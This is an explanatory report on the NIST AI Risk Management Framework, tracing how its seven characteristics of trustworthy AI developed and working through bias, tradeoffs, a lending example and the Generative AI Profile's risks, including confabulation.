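# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its characteristics of trustworthy AI

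## What the framework is and the NIST work that led to it

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, build, buy or use AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on 26 January 2023, as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had directed. The framework centres on seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, which should be safe; valid and reliable; privacy-enhanced; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; fair, with harmful bias managed; and accountable and transparent.

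NIST is part of the Commerce Department and described itself as a non-regulatory agency that advances measurement science, standards and technology (NIST, 2019). It wrote the framework for organisations of any size in any sector, after a public request for information, three workshops and two rounds of comment on drafts. NIST promised a formal review by 2028, but in 2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page carried a notice that the agency was already revising version 1.0.

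Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an organisation that the attorney general pursues under the act can defend itself by showing substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile (a 2024 companion to the framework) or another recognised risk framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also gave legal weight to following the framework, but the state repealed and replaced that act in 2026.

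NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The consequences may be good or bad, though most of the guidance concerns harm to people, organisations, society or the environment. The framework sets no maximum acceptable risk. Each organisation decides its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives, so two hospitals could both follow the guidance faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same diagnostic tool. NIST comes closest to a fixed limit when it advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk.

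The practical half of the framework sorts the work into four functions, named Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and divides each into numbered outcomes called subcategories. A hospital with a new diagnostic tool can serve as the example:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and culture across the whole organisation. The hospital keeps an inventory of the AI systems it runs (GOVERN 1.6).
- **Map** establishes what a particular system is for and where it will operate. Staff document the limits of the tool's knowledge and how doctors will use and oversee its output (MAP 2.2).
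- **Measure** covers testing and tracking. Staff evaluate the tool for fairness and bias and record the results (MEASURE 2.11).
- **Manage** covers the response. The hospital assigns someone the means and the responsibility to switch the tool off if it performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4).

The Govern function applies across the other three. NIST expects most users to move from Govern to Map, but it describes the actions as neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence. The characteristics of trustworthy AI appear early in the practical half of the framework, under GOVERN 1.2, where organisations build them into their policies and procedures. NIST wrote that using the framework alone will not supply the incentives or the change of culture that risk management needs.

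### Seven properties in the 2019 standards plan

NIST began listing the characteristics of trustworthy AI before it wrote the framework. In February 2019 a presidential order directed the agency to plan the federal government's part in writing technical standards for AI. NIST delivered the plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), that August, and proposed in it that standards for trustworthiness should cover accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. The list was not yet settled, since a box elsewhere in the plan adds accountability as an eighth characteristic.

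NIST left privacy out of the seven and put it in a separate table of "non-technical" standards, beside governance and societal and ethical considerations. The people it consulted broadly agreed that AI standards must take societal and ethical questions into account, but NIST found it unclear how to do that, or whether the science was yet good enough to support such provisions. Fairness was not among the seven either; the closest entry was objectivity. One would expect a measurement agency to separate properties that looked testable from contested values in this way. Yet trustworthiness was the only one of the nine areas of AI standardisation NIST surveyed that had no finished standards, even for the properties that looked testable.

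### Trust and trustworthiness in the withdrawn draft of 2021

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness is what would make that attitude warranted. NIST's 2019 plan treated the two together, since the agency wanted trustworthy systems partly because trust would speed the adoption of AI. Stanton and Jensen (2021) distinguished them in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that NIST released for comment. They argued that a system can meet every technical requirement and still go unused, because people act on what they perceive. In an example they took from earlier research on automation, some people use cash machines and others refuse, although the machines are the same for everyone, so the difference must lie in the people.

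The draft contains a model of how much a given user will trust a given system in a given context. At the top level it has two terms:

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

User trust potential covers the user's own characteristics, such as personality, culture, age, technical competence and past experience of AI. Perceived system trustworthiness is the user's view of a particular system doing a particular job. It is a product of user experience (roughly, how usable the system is) and perceived technical trustworthiness. Stanton and Jensen built perceived technical trustworthiness from nine factors, which were the seven properties of 2019 plus accountability and privacy.

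Each of the nine factors contributes its pertinence multiplied by its sufficiency, and these contributions are added together. Pertinence is how much the factor matters in the context. The user rates it from 1 to 10, and that rating is divided by the total of all nine ratings to give the factor's share. Sufficiency is whether the system is good enough on that factor for what is at stake. It equals the measured value divided by the risk of the context, which is also rated from 1 to 10.

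Stanton and Jensen illustrate the model with two hypothetical cases. In one, a doctor in a critical care unit receives diagnoses from an AI system, and the risk is 10. In the other, a student on a college campus receives song suggestions, and the risk is 2.

| Factor | Importance to the doctor | Diagnostic system's value | Importance to the student | Music system's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
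| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

Accuracy is 90% in both systems. The doctor's ratings sum to 65, so the pertinence of accuracy is 9/65, or 0.138 (the draft's figure of 0.1238 is an arithmetic error). Its sufficiency is 0.90/10, or 0.09, and its contribution is about 0.012. The student's ratings sum to 44, which gives a pertinence of 0.205 and a sufficiency of 0.45. The contribution is therefore 0.092, more than seven times the doctor's, because the worst outcome for the student is a bad song.

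Stanton and Jensen did the calculation only for accuracy. Extending it to all nine factors with their figures gives a perceived technical trustworthiness of about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music system, although the diagnostic system scores at least as high on every factor in the table. The diagnostic system's total is lower only because its risk is higher. At a risk of 2, it would score 0.37, above the music system.

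The calculation also shows a flaw in dividing by risk. A diagnostic system that scored 100% on every factor could reach no more than 0.1, well below a music recommender with no privacy, no objectivity and hardly any safety. Stanton and Jensen intended the results as probabilities, but 0.1 is not a plausible probability of trusting a perfect system. They called the multiplication illustrative and left open for research how to rate risk and scale sufficiency. The model is best read as a claim that people demand more of a system when more is at stake, not as a way to compute anyone's trust.

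It was also somewhat unclear what the nine factors were. In its press release on the draft, NIST (2021) said that they differed from the technical requirements of trustworthy AI that the agency was developing with industry. But Stanton and Jensen's draft introduced the nine as the characteristics that "define AI system trustworthiness". They used the same list to describe both the system and what a user perceives and weighs.

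NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, three weeks before it published the framework, and gave no reason in its notice. The distinction between trustworthiness and trust still matters for reading version 1.0, where NIST expects that managing risk will enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". Stanton and Jensen had argued that trustworthiness does not automatically lead to trust.

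### Four principles for explanations

One property on the list received a report of its own. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what an explanation from an AI system should be like, and NIST published the final version that September. Their principles are:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes. Nothing in this principle requires the reasons to be good.
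- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them. A developer who is hunting for a fault and a customer who has been refused a loan need different things.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the reasons correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. A classifier of bird species that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

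Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, because a system can make the right decision and misdescribe how it got there. An explanation can also be meaningful to its audience but inaccurate. Suppose a bank's opaque lending model treats one group of applicants unfairly. The bank could build a set of simple, readable models that reproduce most of the original's decisions while treating the groups much more evenly, and offer those as the explanation. Applicants and regulators would understand it easily, but it would hide the unfair treatment from them. Researchers had already demonstrated this technique, known as fairwashing, and Phillips and colleagues cited it as one of several ways to exploit an explanation that is not fully accurate.

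Phillips and colleagues then applied the principles to people as a baseline, since doctors, judges and forensic scientists also have to give reasons for grave decisions. From their review of psychological research, they concluded that people's explanations of their own judgements are "largely unreliable". People readily produce explanations, but putting a judgement into words can make the judgement worse. In studies of lie detection, participants did better when a task drew on their impressions indirectly than when they had to declare whether someone was lying. Expert explanations are not reliably meaningful to others either. Research on forensic evidence had found that most types of explanation that scientists give to juries mislead or confuse them.

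This weakens a familiar argument that a human expert is preferable to an opaque system because the expert can give reasons. It does not settle what standard machines should meet. Phillips and colleagues noted that some people want AI held to a much higher standard than humans while others would accept the same standard, but did not take a side themselves.

The framework reuses the phrase "knowledge limits" in MAP 2.2, but there people document the limits, whereas in the 2021 report the system itself identifies when it is operating outside them. Documenting the limits is easier and perhaps more realistic, since Phillips and colleagues had found little work on building or evaluating systems that can identify their own limits.

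### From twelve items to seven headings

The list grew again in the explainability report, whose summary has twelve items. The new list drops objectivity, includes resilience under security, and adds robustness, interpretability, transparency, fairness and the mitigation of harmful bias.

The initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), released in March, sorted the same twelve into three classes. *Technical characteristics* are under the direct control of designers and developers, who can measure them by standard criteria such as error rates. *Socio-technical characteristics* depend on how people use and perceive a system; measuring them required considerable human judgement and could not yet be automated. *Guiding principles* are broader social norms, for which NIST saw no objective standard because they vary between societies. Safety, one of the seven technical properties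 in 2019, was now socio-technical, as was privacy, which had been in the separate table.

The draft did not separate these categories consistently. NIST listed transparency as a guiding principle but also mentioned it when describing the socio-technical class, and the draft's overview listed equity as a guiding principle where the later chapter listed transparency.

NIST's second draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (August 2022) replaced the classes with seven headings, most of which joined two properties. The table shows where each item went. NIST did not publish a record of these changes for the whole period, and the link from objectivity to fairness in particular is an inference from the order of events.

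| 2019 plan | 2021 user-trust draft | March 2022 draft | Heading in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability | Accuracy, reliability | Accuracy, reliability, robustness (technical) | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Safety | Safety (socio-technical) | Safe |
| Security, resiliency | Security, resiliency | Resilience or machine-learning security (technical) | Secure and resilient |
| Accountability, in a box only | Accountability | Accountability, transparency (guiding principles) | Accountable and transparent |
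| Explainability | Explainability | Explainability, interpretability (socio-technical) | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy, set apart as non-technical | Privacy | Privacy (socio-technical) | Privacy-enhanced |
| Objectivity | Objectivity | Managing bias (socio-technical), fairness (guiding principle) | Fair, with harmful bias managed |

Validity is the only new term in the headings. In March, accuracy and reliability helped to establish it. From August, it came first in the list, and accuracy and robustness became parts of it.

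NIST's note to reviewers of the August draft attributes the changes only to "constructive feedback". In version 1.0, NIST describes all the characteristics as socio-technical, which better suggests why it dropped the three classes. If even accuracy depends on who uses a system and for what, a separate socio-technical class has no purpose. That view is defensible, but the seven headings no longer show, as the March draft did, which properties engineers could test by standard methods and which called for a judgement about values.

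Commenting on the August draft, the consultancy Avanade objected that "accountable" describes the people and organisations behind a system, not the system itself, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan. NIST kept both terms, but it reworded the fairness heading, which in August was "fair and bias is managed", adding the word "harmful" and moving the heading from third place to last.

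NIST also made a less visible edit to its description of how the characteristics combine. In August it wrote that trustworthiness is greater than the sum of its parts, but in January 2023 it wrote that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Stanton and Jensen had imagined a diagnostic system whose accountability was zero, although the doctor gave accountability the highest importance. In their sum, the other eight factors make up for that zero, whereas under the wording of version 1.0 it would determine the system's trustworthiness.

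## The seven characteristics and how they differ

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third section of the framework, defines the seven characteristics and includes a diagram of how they relate. "Valid and reliable" is the base of the diagram because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A tumour detector that misses most tumours does not deserve trust, however well it protects patients' records. Five characteristics are above the base: safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside them because it relates to all the others. Transparency does not guarantee that a system is accurate, secure or fair, but it is difficult to check these qualities without it.

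NIST borrowed many of its definitions. The definition of validation comes from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Those of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety come from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). That vocabulary also defines security, privacy, transparency and accountability, but NIST used its own wording for those. The vocabulary does not define fairness or explainability as characteristics.

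The Measure function has one subcategory for each characteristic:

| Characteristic | Source of the definition | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | ISO 9000 and ISO/IEC | Demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents the limits of generalising beyond the conditions of its development (MEASURE 2.5) |
| Safe | ISO/IEC | Evaluates safety risks regularly, and demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely (MEASURE 2.6) |
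| Secure and resilient | Adapted from ISO/IEC for resilience, NIST's own for security | Evaluates and documents both (MEASURE 2.7) |
| Accountable and transparent | NIST's own | Examines and documents the associated risks (MEASURE 2.8) |
| Explainable and interpretable | NIST's own | Explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context (MEASURE 2.9) |
| Privacy-enhanced | NIST's own | Examines and documents privacy risk (MEASURE 2.10) |
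| Fair, with harmful bias managed | NIST's own | Evaluates fairness and bias, and documents the results (MEASURE 2.11) |

Only MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6 call for organisations to demonstrate that the system has the characteristic. An organisation could complete MEASURE 2.11 by finding and documenting that its system is unfair; the Manage function covers what it does next. NIST also lets an organisation leave a characteristic unmeasured if it documents the omission (MEASURE 1.1).

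### Validity, reliability, accuracy and robustness

Validation is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Validity therefore belongs to a system and a use together, and a change of use calls for new evidence. The other three terms are easy to confuse with it:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.
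- **Accuracy** is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true.
- **Robustness** is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. NIST treats "generalizability" as another name for it.

Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores recorded job interviews. It gives the same recording the same score every time, so it is reliable in at least one respect. Its scores closely match a panel of managers' scores, so it is accurate by the standard the employer has accepted. But if the managers' scores do not predict who does the job well, the tool is not valid for choosing staff. If its scores match the panel's less closely when applicants record themselves on cheap phones, it is not robust either.

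*Measure*, a page of NIST's Playbook, specifically covers the employer's mistake. The Playbook is a companion to the framework that suggests actions for each subcategory. Developers cannot observe qualities such as hireability or honesty directly, so they measure a proxy. NIST advises them to show that the proxy measures the concept it is meant to measure (construct validity), that other variables do not explain the result (internal validity) and that the result holds outside the training conditions (external validity).

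Under the framework, a robust system should maintain its performance and also minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. NIST warns that robustness and accuracy can conflict. Developers who fit the interview tool closely to one company's recordings may make it more accurate there and less accurate everywhere else. The definition of robustness covers performance under "a variety of" circumstances. ISO/IEC adapted it from an earlier AI standard that said "any" circumstances, so someone still has to specify which ones count.

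A system can be valid and reliable but lack another of the seven characteristics. For example, a program that correctly predicts, month after month, which employees are about to resign is valid and reliable for that purpose, but it is not privacy-enhanced if it works by reading their private messages.

### Safety, security and resilience

A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The claim covers only those conditions, so a delivery robot that is safe on dry pavements may not be safe on ice. MEASURE 2.6 partly makes up for this restriction, because the organisation also shows that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits. The Playbook suggests stress tests, trials under conditions like those of past accidents and near misses, and records of how quickly staff respond to failures.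 A robot that stopped whenever anything moved nearby might pass all these checks without ever delivering a parcel, which would make it safe but not valid.

NIST defines security as maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. Common threats to AI systems include adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause errors), data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and theft of the model or its data. Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected events or changes, or to keep working through them and degrade safely when necessary. These events need not be attacks. For example, an online service that recovers quickly from a flood in its data centre is resilient, but it is not secure if strangers can download its customers' records.

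NIST writes that security includes resilience, so under the framework a system cannot be fully secure without being resilient. ISO/IEC defines security more narrowly, as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm a system. Under that definition, a system could be fully secure without being resilient.

Resilience is also similar to robustness. A speech recogniser that still works on a noisy street is robust, whereas one that switches to a keypad when its microphone breaks is resilient.

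The Playbook recommends testing both security and resilience through red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They can measure how long it takes to bypass the system's defences and check whether it returns to normal afterwards. Such tests would not reveal every fault. Software that monitors online exams could resist all tampering and recover from every outage but still be unfair, if it wrongly accused students with dark skin more often than others.

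### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

NIST writes that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency, but it never defines accountability outright. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines being accountable as being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information can range from the training data to who decided to deploy the system, and when. A company can be transparent without being accountable if it publishes all of this but makes nobody answerable for errors.

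The Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE 2.8 mostly concern people and organisations. They include counting complaints and how often operators override the system, measuring how long replies take, and recording who decided to go ahead with the system. NIST adds that transparency efforts should take into account the resources they require and the need to protect proprietary information.

Transparency, explainability and interpretability answer different questions. If a lender's system refuses someone a loan, the answers might be:

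- **Transparency answers "what happened".** The system used the applicant's credit file and gave a score of 41, below the cut-off of 50, and an employee confirmed the refusal.
- **Explainability answers "how".** The model adds points for income and subtracts points for debts and missed payments.
- **Interpretability answers "why", and what the output means to the user.** The applicant's debts are high for their income, and a score of 41 means that the model predicts a greater chance of default than the lender accepts.

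NIST's usage can mislead readers who know the technical literature, where "interpretable" often describes a model simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree. The Playbook lists decision trees among the approaches that are "inherently explainable". For more complex models, it recommends testing whether explanations are faithful to the model and whether their audience understands them. These criteria are similar to two of the four principles from Phillips and colleagues.

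A city might publish the code and training data of a system that detects benefit fraud, and name the official responsible for it. The system would be transparent and accountable, but if half of its accusations were false, it would not be valid. A bank might screen card payments with five rules that anyone can understand. The rules would be explainable and interpretable, but not very secure, since a thief who learned them could make only purchases they allow.

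### Privacy

NIST defines privacy as the norms and practices that help safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. These typically concern freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over facets of their identity such as their bodies, data and reputation. This definition covers more than data security. A shop could store its customers' records securely and still violate their privacy by using their purchases to infer who is pregnant. NIST says AI systems can create new privacy risks by making it possible to infer previously private information in this way.

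Under MEASURE 2.10, the Playbook suggests measuring how easily someone could identify individuals in the data. One such measure is k-anonymity, which a dataset has if every person in it shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. The Playbook also suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise scaled so that any one person's data has little effect on the results.

A sleep-tracking app that processes its recordings on the user's phone and deletes them every morning would protect privacy well. But it would be neither explainable nor interpretable if it only gave a score out of 100, without showing what raised or lowered it.

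### Three kinds of bias, and why removing bias is not enough

NIST writes that fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, and that standards of fairness differ between cultures and applications. It does not give a single definition. Bias also has several senses. In statistics, it means systematic error, which, unlike random error, does not average out over many cases. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, in which someone is treated worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

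Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, argued that most work on AI bias concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked institutions and people. They described three categories, which the framework adopts. A hypothetical hospital tool that selects patients for extra care could have all of them:

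- **Systemic bias** comes from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups over others. If the hospital has long referred fewer poor patients to specialists, its records will make poor patients look less in need of care.
- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from systematic errors in data and algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the population. The tool may work badly for rural patients if few of them are in the training data.
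- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from the mental shortcuts people use when they interpret information or fill in gaps. A nurse may accept a low score and overlook signs that the patient is getting worse.

None of these requires prejudice or intent to discriminate. Better data would help mainly with the second kind. Schwartz and colleagues warned that being aware of human biases does not give people control over them.

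Software that infers gender from faces shows how hard it can be to equalise accuracy across groups. It often classifies young boys as female and older women as male. Unrepresentative training data lowers accuracy for some groups, but accuracy also depends on how much men's and women's faces differ, which appears to vary with age and ethnic group. A more representative dataset might therefore not close the gap completely.

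Schwartz and colleagues concluded that no AI system can have zero risk of bias, and that some bias is useful, as when a shopping site learns a customer's preferences. The framework therefore describes harmful bias as "managed" rather than eliminated.

Mitigating bias does not guarantee fairness. NIST gives the example of a system that makes roughly balanced predictions across demographic groups but that people with disabilities cannot use. Average results can also hide harm to individuals. Under US disability law, an employer may have to change a test for a single applicant whose disability prevents them from showing that they can do the job. Schwartz and colleagues pointed out that removing differences between groups would not necessarily remove that obligation.

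The Playbook names several measures of fairness without recommending one over the others. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives a favourable prediction, and equalized odds compares the rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. A system can do well on such measures and still be useless. For example, an emergency-room tool that was wrong about one patient in three, at the same rate in every group, might satisfy equalized odds but would be neither valid nor safe.

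### Tradeoffs, context and thresholds

NIST expects organisations to balance the characteristics according to how they will use the system. It does not expect every characteristic to apply in every setting, or those that do to matter equally. It also gives examples of how they can conflict. Making a system more interpretable may reduce privacy, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. When data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can then affect decisions about fairness.

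Measurement can show that a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, which according to NIST depends on the values at stake. The organisation should resolve the tradeoff transparently and be able to justify its decision. People must also use judgement to choose the metrics and exact thresholds.

A system's developer and the organisation that deploys it may see the same characteristic differently, so NIST recommends involving experts in the field and people with an interest in the outcome. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page on responding to risk, describes the choice between performance and transparency as a tradeoff that may need regular reassessment. It also advises organisations to consider alternatives that do not use AI.

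### A lending example

Suppose a lender tests a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The lender allows an overall error rate of at most 10%. It tests the model on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes are known, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The lender then retrains the model with random noise, so that the model reveals less about the individuals in its training data, and repeats the test.

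| | Without noise | With noise | Characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in group A | 48 of 800 (6%) | 56 of 800 (7%) | Valid and reliable |
| Errors in group B | 32 of 200 (16%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | Valid and reliable |
| Errors overall | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | Valid and reliable |
| Gap between the groups | 10 percentage points | 15 percentage points | Fair |

The model passes both times, but 12 of the 20 extra errors are in group B, which makes up only a fifth of the applicants. The overall rate doesn't show this because group A counts for four times as much in the average: 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 22% = 10%. If group A's error rate had stayed at 6%, group B's could have reached 26% without pushing the overall rate past the limit.

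The second pass is also less certain than it looks. The Playbook recommends confidence intervals, which show how far a result might vary by chance. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample, the 95% interval for the overall error rate is about 6.3% to 9.7% without noise and 8.1% to 11.9% with it. The first interval is entirely below the limit, but the second extends well above it.

The noise is meant to protect privacy, but the error counts do not show how much protection it provides. The lender would have to measure that separately under MEASURE 2.10. The figures also do not show whether the model resists attack, whether an applicant could understand a refusal, or who would be accountable for a mistake. A single test also provides little evidence that the model is reliable over time.

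The framework leaves most of the decisions to the lender:

- **Which errors matter.** Refusing someone who would have repaid harms the applicant, while lending to someone who defaults costs the lender money and may also leave the borrower worse off. The table counts both as one error.
- **What limit to set.** The 10% limit is the lender's own, and so is the choice to apply it to all applicants together instead of to each group.
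- **How large a gap to accept.** The Playbook tells organisations to define acceptable differences in performance in line with their policies, business requirements, the law and ethical standards, and to decide what to do if a gap exceeds them. It does not give a number.
- **How much privacy is worth the extra errors.** The lender could use less noise, collect more data on group B, have staff review the model's decisions or abandon the model.

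The law narrows these choices, and NIST tells organisations to follow it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. But a legal test may require figures that are not in the table, which shows only errors and not how many people in each group would get a loan. One federal guideline for employers, for example, compares the rates at which groups are selected.

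NIST says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which suggests that a good average cannot make up for a 22% error rate in group B. But NIST does not specify how bad a result has to be before a characteristic counts as weak.

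## The Generative AI Profile and the dispute over which risks belong

Errors are harder to define for a chatbot that staff use to summarise medical notes and write wedding speeches than for a model that predicts loan repayment, where a lender can count the wrong predictions. NIST covered generative AI systems such as this chatbot on 26 July 2024 in a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had directed the agency to write it. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but the framework remained in force as voluntary guidance, according to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares three governance schemes.

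The Profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. After each description, NIST names the characteristics of trustworthy AI that are relevant to it:

| Risk | What it covers | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safe; explainable and interpretable |
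| Confabulation | Confident false output | Valid and reliable; safe; explainable and interpretable; fair |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime | Safe; secure and resilient |
| Data privacy | Leaking or inferring personal information | Safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced |
| Environmental impacts | Harm from the computing that models need | Safe; accountable and transparent |
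| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Stereotypes, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output | Valid and reliable; fair |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unwarranted aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it | All except secure and resilient |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale, whether accidental or deliberate | Valid and reliable; safe; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
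| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | Accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced; fair |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent | Safe; privacy-enhanced; fair |
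| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models and software from other suppliers | All seven |

NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence at the time, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, for example, it cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning an attack beyond what a search engine offered. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, and NIST advised organisations to keep monitoring the risk.

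### Which characteristics recur and which risks fit poorly

The profile pairs "safe" with ten of its twelve risks, all but bias and intellectual property. It pairs "secure and resilient" with four, "explainable and interpretable" with five, and each of the other four characteristics with six. NIST gives no reasons for these pairings and seems to use "safe" more loosely here than in the framework, so the counts do not show that it considers safety the most important characteristic.

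A footnote in the Profile suggests sorting the risks into malfunctions, misuse and effects on society as a whole. The seven characteristics suit malfunctions best. A chatbot that invents a drug dose is not valid and may not be safe.

Misuse is harder to fit under the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI. An image generator that produces a convincing fake of a named person is accurately doing what its user asked. Accuracy can also increase the risk, since a model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is more dangerous than one that gets them wrong. "Secure" does not fully cover misuse either, because a company could protect its model perfectly against intruders and still sell it to people who use it to break into other systems.

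Some risks arise across many organisations rather than within any single system. NIST mentions "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail together. Suppose ten employers each use a different screening model, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If the employers share one model, the chance is one in ten. Each employer would measure the same 10% error rate in both cases, so testing one employer's system would not reveal the difference.

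Environmental impacts have a similar problem. The definition of safety mentions the environment, but emissions add up across many systems, and NIST notes that there is no agreed method of estimating them for generative AI. Intellectual property also fits badly, because none of the seven characteristics concerns authors' rights. NIST lists "fair" for this risk, although that characteristic is about bias and discrimination. For the value chain, NIST lists all seven characteristics, which doesn't help an organisation decide what to test first.

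### Confabulation, from definition to action

Most of the Profile consists of tables that list 212 suggested actions under 49 of the framework's subcategories. Each action has a code, such as GV-1.3-002, where GV stands for Govern, 1.3 is the subcategory and 002 marks the second action under it. NIST also tags each action with the risks it addresses.

NIST uses "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, and notes that some commenters thought the popular word attributed human traits to machines. The term covers false statements that a system presents confidently, and output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output in the same context. NIST regards confabulation as a natural result of how these models work. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, which can produce sentences that are likely but false.

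NIST links confabulation to four characteristics of trustworthy AI, which are validity, safety, explainability and fairness. The first three links are easy to explain. False output is not valid. It can also be unsafe, as in NIST's example of a doctor who prescribes the wrong treatment after relying on a false summary of a patient's records. It undermines explainability because a model can generate false reasoning or citations to support its answer, which would fail Phillips and colleagues' principle of explanation accuracy. The link to fairness is less clear, but one possible reason is that a model may confabulate more often in some languages or about some groups.

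Suppose a law firm wants a tool that drafts memos and cites past cases. Under GV-1.3-002, the firm sets a minimum performance standard and reviews that standard before deciding whether to deploy the tool. NIST does not provide a number, so the firm decides that at most 1% of the citations may be false.

Under MS-2.5-003, staff then check the sources and citations in the tool's output. If they check 100 citations and all are genuine, they have not yet shown that the tool meets the standard, because a tool with a false-citation rate of 3% would pass that check about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, they would need about 300 genuine citations in a row. The tool's bar exam score would not be an adequate substitute for these checks, since NIST warns that success in tests designed for humans does not guarantee validity (MS-2.5-001 gives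 the general rule).

Under MG-4.1-002, the firm monitors the tool for confabulation after release and evaluates whether the monitoring works. Lawyers may ask questions unlike those in the test, which could raise the rate of false citations.

The confabulation tag appears on 18 actions, the information integrity tag on about 70, and the environmental impacts tag on only four. These counts differ partly because the public working group that NIST consulted concentrated on governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how people have changed it). Some actions that would help the law firm therefore carry only the information integrity tag, including comparing output with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and fact-checking it (MP-2.3-003).

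### What the Action Plan told NIST to remove

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, recommends that NIST revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (reproduced in AGORA, Georgetown University's policy archive, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The effect depends on how literally NIST interprets this recommendation and whether it also edits the Profile, which the White House did not name.

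| Subject | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No specific mention | The information integrity risk, with actions to rank such harms (MP-5.1-002), detect patterns linked to them (MS-1.1-002) and review output for them (MG-2.2-005) |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | GOVERN 3, on the workforce; MAP 1.2, on demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context; the mention of equity under fairness | Teams with varied demographic groups and lived experiences (MP-1.2-001); diverse red teams; possibly parts of the bias risk |
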